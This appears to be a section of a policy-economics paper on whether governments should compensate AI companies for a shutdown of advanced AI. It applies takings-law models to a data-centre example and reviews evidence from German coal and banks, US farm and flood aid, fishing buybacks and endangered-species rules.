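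### Could anyone insure an AI shutdown?

A shutdown is easier to write into an insurance contract than most changes in the law. Kaplow thinks insurance policies that pay a fixed sum are feasible when the government actions they cover are few and easy to specify. A government order that all companies stop training advanced AI systems probably qualifies.

Such a policy would be much harder to price because there is so little history to go on. The Next Web reported that on June 12, 2026, the White House barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The order concerned one company, so it is weak evidence about the odds of a general shutdown, but it did show investors that the government was willing to intervene. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, quotes David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, who thought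 investors should have seen it coming. Linthicum also suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue. He saw this as harmful to research, but if such orders are justified, this is the kind of caution Kaplow wants companies to have.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that it might face "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*) and that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Such warnings help investors take political risk into account, as Kaplow's argument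 requires. But companies rarely attach probabilities to them, so investors still have to guess how much the risks reduce the value of the shares.

Insurers are becoming more cautious about AI in general. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that since January 2026 US insurers have been able to use a standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. A few specialist insurers sell AI cover, with limits of up to $50 million. It pays for failures of the technology, such as leaked data, copyright infringement and false statements by a chatbot, whereas a shutdown could stop a system that was working as its owner intended.

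Adverse selection may also be a bigger problem for insurance against an AI shutdown than Masur and Nash found for regulation in general. Kaplow points out that a company may know more than anyone else about how likely its own product is to be banned, because it did the research. An AI company that had seen alarming test results could buy a large policy before the government or the insurer heard about them.

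Even an insurer that knew the right price would have to pay every claim at once. Masur and Nash's solution, to insure small and unrelated parts of many businesses, does not suit a company whose whole business is advanced AI. Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to cover catastrophic risks. A mutual can work well if one member has an accident and the others help pay. But a general shutdown would hit every member on the same day, so the mutual could pay only from money it had already set aside or cover bought outside the industry.

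One possible model is the US system for nuclear accidents, in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government pays last. That system compensates the victims of an accident. Using it for an AI shutdown would mean compensating the owners of the technology that caused the alarm, and the case for compensating them is weaker.

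Diversified ownership also gives less protection than usual against an AI shutdown. According to Trout and colleagues, AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They warn that a regulatory shock could set off a market crash that no insurer could fully escape. Someone who owns shares in every large American company would therefore still lose heavily from a shutdown. Kaplow argues, however, that the government is in principle no better than financial markets at absorbing a risk that affects the whole economy.

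Founders and employees whose wealth is mostly in their own company's shares are much less diversified than its outside investors, so they have the strongest personal reason to want compensation. But that does not mean the company would build too little without it. Founders and employees can reduce their risk by selling some shares or asking for more of their pay in cash.

Lenders can partly take the place of insurers, because they will charge data centre companies more interest if they fear a shutdown. The extra cost grows with the amount borrowed, much as a premium would. Lenders may also insist on insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism. Trout and colleagues report that borrowers could then no longer meet the insurance terms of their bank loans, which halted major construction projects. If lenders demanded shutdown insurance that nobody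 sold, data centre construction could halt in the same way. A government promise to repay the loans would remove that obstacle, but lenders would then have little reason to charge more interest to the data centres most likely to close.

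## Can refusing compensation also cause overbuilding?

Kaplow's model and the no-compensation result both treat the chance of government action as fixed, whatever owners do. Perry Shapiro helped derive the result for land, but in *Taking the Castle* (2002) he says that its assumptions rarely hold. Real agencies have their own aims and can be influenced by owners.

If the government considers the value of what is on the land before deciding whether to take it, owners who would get no compensation can protect themselves by overbuilding. Suppose an old house is worth $90,000, and a road across the plot would be worth $100,000 to the public. The owner could spend $20,000 on an extension that raises the value of the house by only $15,000. The house would then be worth $105,000, and a government that compares the two values would no longer build the road. The owner builds the extension because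 spending $20,000 to keep a house worth $105,000 is better than losing the house and getting nothing. The public loses a road worth $10,000 more than the original house, and the owner spends $5,000 more on the extension than it adds in value.

An owner who expected to receive the value of the house would not extend it. The owner would have $90,000 without the extension, but only $85,000 with it after paying the builders.

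This is why Blume and colleagues concluded that neither zero nor full compensation is generally efficient when owners can influence whether their land is taken. Without compensation, owners consider the risk that what they build will go to waste, but they also have a reason to build just to make a taking less likely. Full compensation removes that reason, but it also lets owners ignore the risk of waste.

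*An Economic Analysis of Compensation Paid In Government Expropriations* (Cullwick, 2012) describes a remedy that the three economists proposed. The government would compare the public benefit with what the land would be worth if the owner had invested the efficient amount, and ignore any value beyond that. In the example, it would compare the road with a $90,000 house and build the road, so the extension would not save the house. This rule is hard to stick to, because once the extension exists, the government would be demolishing a $105,000 house for a road worth $100,000, and it may well change its mind. Climate policy has a similar problem. *All or nothing* (Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer, 2020) models a government that departs from its announced policy because energy firms lobby it or because it is concerned about its own finances.

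### The data centre when size gives protection

In the data centre example, a centre of size k is worth V(k) = 10k − k²/2 if it stays open and nothing if the government shuts it down, and it costs 4k to build. The chance of a shutdown was fixed at 0.5. Now suppose that each unit of size lowers that chance by 0.05, perhaps because more customers and public services come to depend on a larger centre:

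p(k) = 0.5 − 0.05k

A company that expects no compensation wants to make (1 − p)·V − 4k as large as possible. It stops when one more unit adds exactly what it costs:

(1 − p)·V′ − p′·V = 4

The first term, (1 − p)·V′, is the extra unit's expected earnings. The new term, −p′(k)·V(k), is the value of the protection the unit provides. Since p falls as k rises, p′ is negative (here −0.05) and the new term is positive. It includes V(k), the value of the whole data centre, because each extra unit lowers p for all the others too.

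At 2 units, the best size before, another unit can expect to earn 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. Protection adds 0.05 × 18 = 0.9, for a total of 5.7, so the company keeps building. It stops at about 8.28 units, where another unit would earn only 1.57 and protection would add 2.43, for a total of 4. By then, the chance of a shutdown has fallen to about 9 percent. A fully compensated company still builds 6 units, because a shutdown would cost it nothing and so it doesn't need protection.

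Suppose that the systems are dangerous half the time, whatever the size of the data centre, and that a larger data centre only makes the government more reluctant to order a shutdown. The efficient size is still 2. Both companies overbuild, but the uncompensated one overbuilds more, and the government orders a shutdown in only about 9 cases out of 100 when it should do so in 50. Suppose also that a dangerous system does just enough harm to cancel out its value, which is the least harm that would justify closing it. The expected net benefit to society is 1 at the efficient size, −3 with full compensation and about −8.9 with none. If the harm is greater, the result with no compensation is even worse.

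These results depend on how much protection each unit provides. If the company expects a payment of C after a shutdown, it stops building when:

(1 − p)·V′ + p·C′ − p′·(V − C) = 4

A payment that grows with the data centre adds p·C′, the moral hazard Kaplow describes. But it also reduces the protection term, because the company has less to lose. The table shows the size the company chooses when the chance of a shutdown starts at 50 percent and falls at different rates.

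| Fall in the chance of a shutdown per unit built | No compensation | Half compensation | Full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4.67 | 6 |
| 1 percentage point | 2.91 | 5.09 | 6 |
| 3 percentage points | 5.95 | 5.99 | 6 |
| 5 percentage points | 8.28 | 6.89 | 6 |

If each unit lowers the chance of a shutdown by only one percentage point, refusing compensation still prevents most of the overbuilding. At about three points, what the government promises makes almost no difference. Above that, refusing compensation leads to a larger data centre than promising it. So Kaplow's conclusion is reversed only if size gives a company strong protection.

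This incentive is also weaker for a small company. If the government's decision depends on the size of the whole industry, a company with a tiny share can hardly change that decision, and most of any protection it creates goes to its competitors. A company with a large share has much more reason to build for protection.

### Building early

Owners can also protect themselves by building sooner. *Takings, Compensation, and Equal Treatment for Owners of Developed and Undeveloped Property* (Innes 1997) models a government that takes undeveloped land before developed land, which is sensible because it destroys less. But if the government doesn't compensate owners, they will develop early to reduce the risk of losing their land.

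Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Regulatory Takings*, set out the choice in a simple two-period model. Suppose a piece of land is worth $80,000 if the owner develops it now and $100,000 if the owner waits a year. There is a 30 percent chance that a rare species will move in during that year. The government would then ban development to protect a habitat worth $150,000 to the public, and the land would be worth nothing to the owner. Waiting has an expected value to society of 0.3 × $150,000 + 0.7 × $100,000 = $115,000, so the owner should wait. But for an owner who expects no compensation, waiting has an expected value of only $70,000, so the owner will develop now.

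In this case, any payment above about $33,000 would persuade the owner to wait. The two economists conclude that only a payment equal to the full public benefit guarantees the right choice, because the owner then weighs the same costs and benefits as society. Their result holds only if nobody can stop the owner from developing now and development permanently destroys the public benefit.

Compensation is one way to remove the motive to build early, and Innes finds that treating developed and undeveloped land equally can also do so. If both kinds of owner fare equally well when the government acts, owners gain nothing by building early. Equal treatment may also work better when the government responds to political pressure. In that case, a court rule that requires compensation will often lead to less regulation than is efficient, whereas a rule that requires equal treatment can lead both owners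 and the government to decide efficiently.

Grandfathering is a clear case of unequal treatment. If an AI company expects the government to ban new systems but spare those already in use, it has a reason to launch early. Launching early wouldn't protect its system if it expects the government to shut down the systems already running.

Owners can also change the odds without building anything. In a later article that Miceli and Segerson discuss, Innes considers owners who can make their land less valuable to the public, for example by making it less suitable for an endangered species. Paying them nothing is inefficient in that case too.

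Owners who expect no compensation may also keep quiet. Innes, Polasky and Tschirhart (1998), in *Takings, Compensation and Endangered Species Protection on Private Lands*, point out that compensation rules affect owners' willingness to collect and share information about the conservation value of their land. An uncompensated owner has little reason to invite a biologist to look for rare birds. An AI company that would lose everything in a shutdown has a similar reason to avoid a test that might reveal a danger, or to withhold the result. Kaplow's proposal to charge companies for past harm would encourage them to look for dangers only if they could not avoid the charge by keeping the government ignorant.

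### Governments that respond to cost

Miceli and Segerson show that owners can build to protect their land from being taken even when the government always makes the best decision available at the time. In their model, the owner builds first. The government then learns how much the land would be worth in public use, and takes it only if that value is at least as high as the land's value to the owner. By building more, the owner raises the value that the public use has to match.

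Owners who expect less than the full value of their land therefore invest too much, while those who expect more invest too little because they want the government to take it. To remove both distortions, the payment must be a fixed sum equal to what the land would be worth with the efficient amount of investment. If investment didn't affect the chance of a taking, any fixed sum would work, including zero.

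This result assumes that the government is right when it spares a valuable property. In the data centre example, the government is too lenient with large centres, and the same kind of payment works less well. A data centre of the efficient size is worth 18. A company promised 18 if its centre is shut down would build about 6.86 units, which is better than 8.28 but still far above 2.

A government may instead have fiscal illusion, meaning that it ignores any cost outside its own budget. If it pays no compensation, the value of the property doesn't affect its decision, so owners can't deter it by building more. Owners then invest efficiently given the odds that the government will act, but the government acts too often. Blume and colleagues note that additional compensation may be necessary to correct this.

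Paying only part of the loss can bring back the motive to build more as protection against closure. Suppose the government has promised to pay half the value of any data centre it closes. Closing a 2-unit centre would cost it 9, and closing a 6-unit centre would cost it 21. If the government looks only at its own budget, it will be more reluctant to close the larger one. The company would still lose the other half of the value in a closure, so it has a reason to build more to make closure less likely. Full compensation would remove that reason, because the company would be indifferent to closure.

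A majority of voters can have a similar bias. Shapiro and the economist William Fischel modelled a government that acts for the owners whose land it does not take. They found that partial compensation is best because it balances overbuilding by owners against excessive taking by the government. Shapiro recalls that paying nothing was efficient only if the government cared solely about efficiency or if no owner could influence it at all.

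That seems to contradict the finding that owners overbuild even under a government that always decides well, but the two results rest on different assumptions about what owners can affect. In the model with Fischel, the government picks plots at random and each owner treats the total amount of land taken as given, so nobody can save a plot by improving it. If owners can save their plots that way, paying no compensation is no longer efficient.

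### Paying for mistakes, or for society's gain

Several economists have looked for rules that give both owners and governments good incentives. Miceli and Segerson propose that the government should pay full compensation if a taking is inefficient and nothing if it is efficient. A court would judge efficiency by comparing the public benefit with what the property would be worth if the owner had invested the efficient amount. A government that wants to avoid paying will then make only efficient takings. Owners will expect those takings to happen without payment, and they can't change that by building more, because the court ignores the extra value.

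They think this rule helps explain two puzzling decisions by the US Supreme Court. In 1922, the court required compensation for a Pennsylvania law that made coal companies leave enough coal underground to keep the surface from caving in. In 1987, it refused compensation for a very similar law. In the 1920s the coal was extremely valuable and the land above it much less so, so the law may have cost more than it was worth. By 1987, rising incomes had made the surface land more valuable, and there were many substitutes for the coal.

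The rule works only if a court can tell afterwards whether the government acted efficiently. Leaving that judgment to a court partly answers Kaplow's doubt that a government could pay only for its bad decisions. But a court would struggle to decide whether a disaster would have happened without an AI shutdown.

Hermalin (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Takings*, bases compensation on society's gain from the taking instead of the owner's loss. In one version, the government pays the owner everything the public gains. In the other, the owner gets no compensation but can keep the property by paying the government that amount. Either way, the owner takes full account of the public benefit and has no reason to build just to discourage a taking.

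The version that pays the owner does not encourage people to build too little in the hope of attracting a generous payment. Building a little less changes whether the property is taken only when the public benefit and the value of the property are almost equal, and the owner then gains almost nothing from the taking.

Both versions assume that the public benefit is known, or that the government will report it honestly. The version in which the owner pays also requires the owner to have the money. To stay open, an AI company would have to pay for all the harm that a shutdown would prevent, which no company could afford if the danger is a catastrophe.

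### When the owners pay the tax

In the 2007 model by Miceli, the compensation rule does not affect investment, because the owners who might receive compensation also pay for it. Suppose there are many data centres, each with a fixed 0.5 chance of a shutdown. The government promises to pay a share α of the value of any centre it closes, and raises the money through a tax at rate t on the value of every centre. Each company then expects to make:

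(1 − p)·V + p·α·V − t·V − 4k

The tax rate must be t = p·α to balance the budget. The compensation and the tax then cancel out, so the company expects (1 − p)·V − 4k, the same as it would with neither. It therefore builds 2 units whatever share the government promises to pay. With full compensation, for example, the tax is 50 percent of the data centre's value, which is enough to stop the company from overbuilding.

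This tax works like a fair insurance premium because a company that builds more pays more, whereas the tax in Kaplow's model is a lump sum. The result therefore depends on taxing the assets covered by the promise of compensation in proportion to their value, which general taxation would not do.

Miceli also assumes that the government takes land at random. He acknowledges that it might prefer less developed plots because they are cheaper to clear, but assumes that other considerations, such as location, matter more. If size gives protection, the compensation rule again affects how much companies build. Suppose each unit lowers the chance of a shutdown by 0.05, as before. With no compensation and no tax, a company builds 8.28 units. With full compensation and a tax that just covers the expected payments, it builds about 4.47, provided it treats the tax rate as fixed, as the landowners in his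 model do. It builds less because compensation removes its reason to seek protection and the tax gives it a reason to stay small.

### Does building more make a shutdown less likely?

The effect of refusing compensation depends largely on how the amount companies build affects the chance of a government shutdown. If building more has no effect on that chance, the protection term is zero and Kaplow's argument holds. If building more makes a shutdown less likely, refusing to pay gives companies an extra reason to build, and if the effect is strong enough, they will build more than they would with full compensation.

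Building more could also make a shutdown more likely, since officials may worry most about the largest and most capable systems. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is 0.4 + 0.05k, where k is the number of units built. A company that expects no compensation will then build only 1.33 units, while a fully compensated one will still build 6 and face a 70 percent chance of closure. If the danger rises in the same way and the government acts only when the danger is real, 1.33 units is also best for society. The expected net benefit is 1.3 at that size and −11.4 at 6 units. Paying no compensation is efficient here even though the company can affect the chance of a shutdown, because the only way to lower that chance is to build something less dangerous.

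But if larger data centres really were safer, perhaps because their owners could afford better safeguards, 8.28 units might be the right size in the earlier example, and there would be no overbuilding. Refusing compensation causes overbuilding only when greater size makes the government less willing to order a shutdown but doesn't make the systems correspondingly safer.

Some of an AI company's investments may lower the odds of a shutdown, while others may raise them. Adding servers so that hospitals and banks can rely on an existing system could make the government reluctant to switch it off. But using the same number of chips to train a much more powerful system could give the government a reason to order a shutdown sooner.

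## What does the evidence show about expected relief and investment?

In the models, a promise to pay for losses leads firms to build more of what a government might ban, while a refusal to pay can lead owners to protect themselves by building more or acting early. Economists have looked for both effects in coal power, banking, farming, flood plains, fishing and forestry. Few could observe overbuilding directly, so most measured something that should change with it, such as share prices, the riskiness of loans or the amount of insurance people buy.

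### What shareholders expected for German coal

In 2015 the German government tried to cut electricity production from lignite, a brown coal with very high carbon emissions. It first planned to do this without compensation, then offered to pay, and then learned that the payments might be illegal. Sen and von Schickfus (2019), in *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations*, used this sequence to work out what investors had expected. In an event study, they estimated how a company's shares would normally have moved with the rest of the stock market, and treated any other movement around an announcement as a response to it.

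In March, the economics ministry proposed a "climate levy" of up to €20 a tonne on emissions above a set limit from power stations more than 20 years old. The levy would have made many old lignite plants more expensive to run than plants burning hard coal, and their owners would have received no compensation. Companies, unions and politicians protested. In May, the miners' union suggested paying owners to hold some plants in reserve instead, and the governing coalition agreed in early July. The plan would take 2.7 gigawatts off the market, about 13 percent of Germany's lignite capacity, pay the owners about €1.6 billion, and later close the plants for good.

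In August, the press reported that the German parliament's research service thought the payments might break European Union rules on state aid. A month later, the European Commission said it was considering a formal procedure.

The table gives the average movement in the shares of two utilities, RWE and E.ON, over the five days around each announcement.

| Stage in 2015 | RWE | E.ON |
|---|---|---|
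| Levy without compensation (March to May) | +1.2% | +1.1% |
| Payments for closing plants (May to July) | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| Legal challenge to the payments (July to September) | −10.2% | −7.2% |

Only the falls in the last row are too large to be explained by ordinary fluctuations. Yet the levy was a serious threat to RWE, where old lignite plants made up 31 percent of generating capacity. Sen and von Schickfus calculate that the levy would have cut the company's profits by about 18 percent. The later plan would have cut them by about 5 percent without the payments and raised them slightly with the payments.

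If shareholders had ignored the danger to lignite, the legal challenge would not have worried them. If they had already marked RWE down for losses they expected it to bear, the offer of compensation should have raised its share price. Sen and von Schickfus conclude that shareholders expected the government both to act against lignite and to pay compensation. Because they already expected compensation, they were neither worried by the levy nor pleased by the offer.

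Another possible explanation is that investors already knew about the levy by March. To check, the two economists looked at electricity futures, which are contracts to buy power at a later date. Trading in these jumped when the first reports of the levy appeared and stayed high for several days, so the proposal seems to have surprised people in the power market. Shareholders may still have expected the levy to fail because it faced so much opposition, in which case they had no reason to sell in March, with or without compensation. By September the coalition had committed to closing plants, and closure without compensation may have looked more likely.

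The size of the effect is also uncertain. RWE had published disappointing results just before the August report, and correcting for them greatly reduces the report's estimated effect. In September, E.ON's shares fell by 22 percent and RWE's by 15 percent, although old lignite plants made up only 8 percent of E.ON's capacity. Both companies also owned nuclear plants, and in the same few days the press covered a study which found that nuclear operators had set aside too little money to dismantle reactors. The study does not seem to have caused the falls, because shares in EnBW, a third utility with nuclear plants but no lignite plants old enough for the levy, did not fall significantly. Still, the headline estimate of a loss of more than 20 percent is about twice the average fall in RWE's shares during the legal challenge.

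This event study measures shareholders' expectations, not how much companies built. The levy applied only to plants that were already more than 20 years old, so hopes of a payment in 2015 cannot have caused anyone to build them. The study does support an earlier step in Kaplow's argument, that investors take compensation into account before they receive it, and it suggests they may do so before anyone has promised it. Kaplow's g, the share of the loss that investors expect the government to cover, was probably above zero in March 2015, when the official plan was to pay nothing. If AI investors already expect a rescue, a formal promise would change their behaviour less than it would if they expected nothing.

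### What banks did when their guarantees ended

The largest study of behaviour here is *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010), which examines German savings banks, small local banks that lend mostly to households and businesses in their area. The state guaranteed these banks' debts until 2001. That July, the European Union made Germany end the guarantee after private banks complained that it was an unfair subsidy. The study compares the banks' lending before and after the change, using the accounts of 87,702 business customers of 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006.

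A business's Z-score estimates its risk of failure from items such as profits, sales and debts, and a higher score means a lower risk. After 2001, the savings banks' average customer had a Z-score 7.5 percent higher, and the average loan was 17.2 percent smaller. Customers also paid about half a percentage point more in interest, even though they were safer. This fits the idea that the guarantee had encouraged savings banks to make large, risky loans too cheaply.

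Germany had a recession in 2002 and 2003, which might have made any bank more careful, so Gropp and colleagues made two further comparisons. The average Z-score rose by 0.29 at savings banks that had lent to riskier customers before 2001, compared with 0.08 at the safer ones. They also compared savings banks with 877 other German banks that the change did not affect. Savings banks had been closer to insolvency than these other banks before 2001, but afterwards they became safer while the others became riskier, until the two groups were about equal.

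The guarantee seems to have affected which businesses received loans more than how much the banks lent overall. The average savings bank's loans fell from €0.54 billion to €0.51 billion. This drop was not statistically significant by itself, but it was significant in comparison with the other banks, whose lending grew.

It is less clear why the banks changed. Gropp and colleagues think lenders to the savings banks began to watch them more closely once their own money was at risk. They report that the extra interest investors demanded on savings banks' bonds, compared with safe government debt, rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points around the announcement, while it hardly moved for other banks. But these bonds were already trading before the decision, and Germany kept the guarantee for existing debts. It also covered new debts taken on until July 2005, provided they fell due by the end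 of 2015. Lenders to a savings bank could therefore still rely on the state for most of the period after 2001. If the guarantee is the right explanation, the banks must have become more careful mainly because they knew it would end.

In *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, Körner and Schnabel find the opposite effect, that savings banks took more risk after losing their guarantee. They attribute this to higher borrowing costs, which reduced the value of the banks' future profits and so left them with less to lose by gambling. They trace those costs to the Landesbanken, large regional banks that the savings banks partly own and that suffered badly from the loss of their own guarantees. Gropp and colleagues had allowed for this connection and found that savings banks lent to safer customers where the local Landesbank's credit rating had fallen further. The two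 accounts of the same banks are hard to reconcile, so the evidence that the guarantee had encouraged risky lending is weaker than such a large sample might suggest.

*Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) compares the Landesbanken with other banks. Before July 2001, their business customers were about as risky as those of other banks and paid similar interest. Over the following years, the Landesbanken lent to riskier businesses than other banks did, and at lower rates. The change was greatest at the Landesbanken that stood to lose most from the end of the guarantee. The Landesbanken also sold large amounts of guaranteed bonds while they still could, and put money into other risky investments. By 2006, seven of them sponsored 8.4 percent of the world market in asset-backed commercial paper, a form of short-term borrowing that paid for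 mortgage-backed securities and similar assets.

Fischer and colleagues blame the four-year transition. The banks' future profits lost value as soon as the decision came, but their lenders had no reason to be stricter until 2005. The researchers conclude that governments should not allow long transition periods when they end guarantees. A compensation promise with an announced end date could cause a similar rush, because companies would have a reason to build while the promise still covered them.

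### Farmers and homeowners who count on aid

Disaster aid is a simpler case in one respect, because the people who receive it cannot cause the disaster. Economists call it charity hazard when people take less care or buy less insurance because they expect the government to rescue them.

U.S. farming is a good place to look for evidence on whether expected relief affects investment. Farmers can buy crop insurance, and the government pays about two-thirds of the premiums. Congress also approved extra disaster payments every year from 1990 to 2010, averaging $1.8 billion a year. Government auditors had already complained in 1980 that disaster payments "actually compete with crop insurance because they require no premiums."

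Comparing farmers who receive a lot of aid with farmers who receive little can mislead, because places with worse weather may receive more aid and also have more reason to insure. To avoid this problem, Deryugina and Kirwan (2016), in *Does the Samaritan's Dilemma Matter?*, used differences in aid linked to voting. They reasoned that politicians direct aid towards counties where more people have recently voted for a third-party presidential candidate, because such voters are easier to win over. Farmers are a small part of the electorate, so their insurance choices are unlikely to explain the vote. The method works only if changes in voting affect insurance solely through aid.

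They found that when expected aid rose by 10 percent, farmers spent about 2 percent less on premiums. Farmers tended to choose less generous policies rather than give up insurance. The effect is modest, but it appeared even though the insurance was heavily subsidised and no individual farmer could be sure of receiving aid.

Farmers who expected more aid also spent less on labour and fertiliser, and earned less from their crops. Lower spending can be consistent with the prediction that relief causes overinvestment, because in Kaplow's equation compensation encourages spending that increases the possible loss, such as a larger data centre, and discourages spending that reduces it. A farmer who hires extra workers to save a struggling crop is reducing the loss, and has less reason to do so if the government will pay for a failed harvest. The fertiliser result is harder to explain this way, because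 money spent on fertiliser is lost if the crop later fails. For an AI company, the equivalent of hiring the extra workers would be making a data centre easy to convert to other uses after a shutdown. A promise of compensation could lead it to spend too little on that and too much on the data centre itself.

Evidence about preparation for disasters is similar. Deryugina and Kirwan describe a study by Raschky and Schwindt which found that countries receiving more foreign aid suffered more deaths from storms, perhaps because they had prepared less. The study found no such effect for earthquakes or floods.

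Studies of American flood insurance mostly find that households buy less cover when federal aid is available. Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, compared household insurance purchases between 2000 and 2011 with federal grants and cheap loans to flood victims. R Street, a think tank, summarised an earlier version in *Wharton study finds disaster aid displaces property insurance*. It reported that each additional $1,000 in the average grant in a postal district reduced the average household's demand for cover by up to $6,000. The lost protection may be worth much less than $6,000 to the household, because the last $6,000 of cover pays out only if a flood does enough damage to use up the rest. Deryugina and Kirwan say the earlier version found that households bought less cover after receiving aid but did not stop buying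 insurance.

Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) did find that fewer households bought flood insurance when their county had received more federal money for cleaning up and repairing public infrastructure. Homeowners do not receive this money directly, so they may have taken it as a sign that the government would look after the area.

The evidence is mixed. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found that counties with federal payouts had 5.2 percent more flood insurance policies the following year. This may be because federal money arrives after a flood, and a recent flood is itself a good reason to buy insurance. Kousky and colleagues, and Davlasheridze and Miao, used statistical methods intended to separate the effect of aid from that of the flood, so their results are probably a better guide to the effect of aid.

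However, these results measure how much insurance people buy, while Kaplow's concern is with the extra houses they build in risky places. If a family cancels part of its flood cover, more of the potential loss falls on the family or the taxpayer, but no extra house is built. There is also little insurance against an AI shutdown, so a government promise would displace little of it. The finding about farm labour may therefore be more relevant to AI than the findings about premiums.

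### Paying people to stop fishing

Fishing buybacks are a closer parallel to a ban with compensation. When a fleet is large enough to threaten fish stocks, governments sometimes shrink it by buying boats or licences from their owners. Supporters regard these buybacks as one of the few useful fishing subsidies. Critics say that they often fail because new boats gradually replace the old ones. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) report this criticism and take it further in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*.

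Owners may also anticipate a buyback. Someone who expects the government to pay a good price for surplus boats has less to lose by buying one now, or by keeping an old one that is no longer worth using. The extra boats then give the government more reason to hold a buyback. Clark, Munro and colleagues call this a time consistency problem in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, because a government that would like owners to expect no payment will still want to pay once there are too many boats.

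Clark and colleagues also consider whether managing the fishery with individual transferable quotas would help. Under these quotas, each owner has a right to a share of the total catch and can sell that right. Buying a second boat does not entitle an owner to more fish, which should discourage overbuilding. But they conclude that quotas cannot be relied on to remove the problem completely.

This argument is theoretical, so it does not show how many boats owners have bought in the hope of selling them to the government.

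### Landowners who acted before the rules reached them

The best evidence for the opposite danger, that people will act wastefully to avoid an uncompensated loss, comes from the US Endangered Species Act. The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in old pine forests in the American South. Under rules the government adopted in 1985, a private landowner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, without compensation. A single colony prevented the owner from cutting timber worth between $30,000 and $200,000. But the rules applied only once the birds had arrived, so an owner could legally keep them away by cutting down the trees first.

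Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners cut their trees early. Owners with more woodpeckers nearby should be more likely to do so. Their choice is much like the one in Miceli and Segerson's example of the rare species.

Lueck and Michael used data on 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina that the US Forest Service surveyed in the mid-1980s and again about five years later. Owners had cut the trees on 385 of the plots by the second survey. Lueck and Michael counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, and controlled for the age, species and value of the trees.

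A plot of 50-year-old trees with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1 percent chance of being cut during the period. The chance was 50.9 percent with 171 colonies within that distance, the average for the area with the most birds. Owners in that area also cut their trees about three years sooner than owners in areas with few birds did. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably cut much earlier, rather than everyone cutting slightly earlier. One landowner, Ben Cone, began cutting trees at 40 years old instead of 80 to keep woodpeckers from spreading across his land.

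They estimate that owners cut between about 5,100 and 15,100 acres of mature pine to avoid the rules protecting the woodpeckers. In ideal conditions, that would have been enough habitat for 25 to 76 colonies. Private land in the Sandhills, the part of the state with the most woodpeckers, had only 84 colonies in the early 1980s.

The results for colonies within 10 and 15 miles are only just statistically significant, and the result for 5 miles is not significant. Lueck and Michael suggest this is because some owners closest to the birds were already under the rules and could no longer cut. But Zhang also found, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear the whole area when they did. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, studied building on land that might become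 protected habitat. They estimate that the prospect of regulation brought development forward by about a year, and found that land on the official habitat map lost value when the government published the map.

*Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998) found that forestry companies responded to the threat of woodpeckers on their land but other private owners did not. If businesses generally respond more readily, studies of homeowners and small farmers may understate how strongly AI companies would respond.

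When Lueck and Michael (2004) looked at North Carolina again, they found early cutting in the 1980s but little evidence of it in the 1990s. By then the government had begun to relax the rules, drafting guidelines in 1992 that halved the old forest an owner had to protect. From 1995, owners who agreed to protect the birds they already had also faced no new restrictions if more arrived. The timing alone cannot prove that these changes explain the difference, but if they do, reducing the threatened loss also reduced the damage owners did to avoid it, as the theory predicts.

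None of these studies directly compares compensated and uncompensated owners, so we cannot tell from them how much early cutting a promise of payment would have prevented. Cutting early to keep woodpeckers away also cost owners little in lost timber, because an owner interested only in timber would normally cut southern pines at 30 to 35 years anyway. An AI company that built a larger data centre to make a shutdown less likely would have to spend a great deal of its own money first. The forest studies therefore support the claim that owners will try to escape an uncompensated rule, but they are weaker evidence that companies would do so when it is expensive.

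### How similar are these cases to a promise for AI?

The effect of a promise should depend on how likely people think payment is, whether the payment rises with their investment, and whether they can influence what the government does. The cases differ in all three respects.

| Case | How likely relief seemed | Whether relief rose with investment | Whether investors could affect the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
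| German lignite | Shareholders apparently expected it before the government offered it | Payments replaced the lost revenue of particular plants | Industry and unions helped to change the policy |
| German savings banks | The law guaranteed it until 2001 | The guarantee covered all of a bank's debts | Riskier lending made a rescue more likely |
| US farms | Congress paid every year, but each farmer's share was uncertain | Aid depended largely on crop losses | Farmers could not affect the weather |
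| US flood aid | Uncertain | Household grants covered uninsured losses | Homeowners could not affect the weather |
| Fishing buybacks | Higher if owners saw a buyback coming | An extra boat could bring an extra payment | A larger fleet made a buyback more likely |
| Woodpecker habitat | Owners expected no payment | No payment | Owners could avoid the rule by cutting early |

A formal promise to AI companies would most resemble the savings banks' guarantee in its certainty. But a savings bank could make a rescue more likely by lending to businesses that might not repay. Kaplow's basic model does not include this additional incentive, so the change in the banks' lending is a poor guide to the size of the effect he describes. An AI company would have the same incentive only if building more, or building more dangerous systems, made a compensated shutdown more likely.

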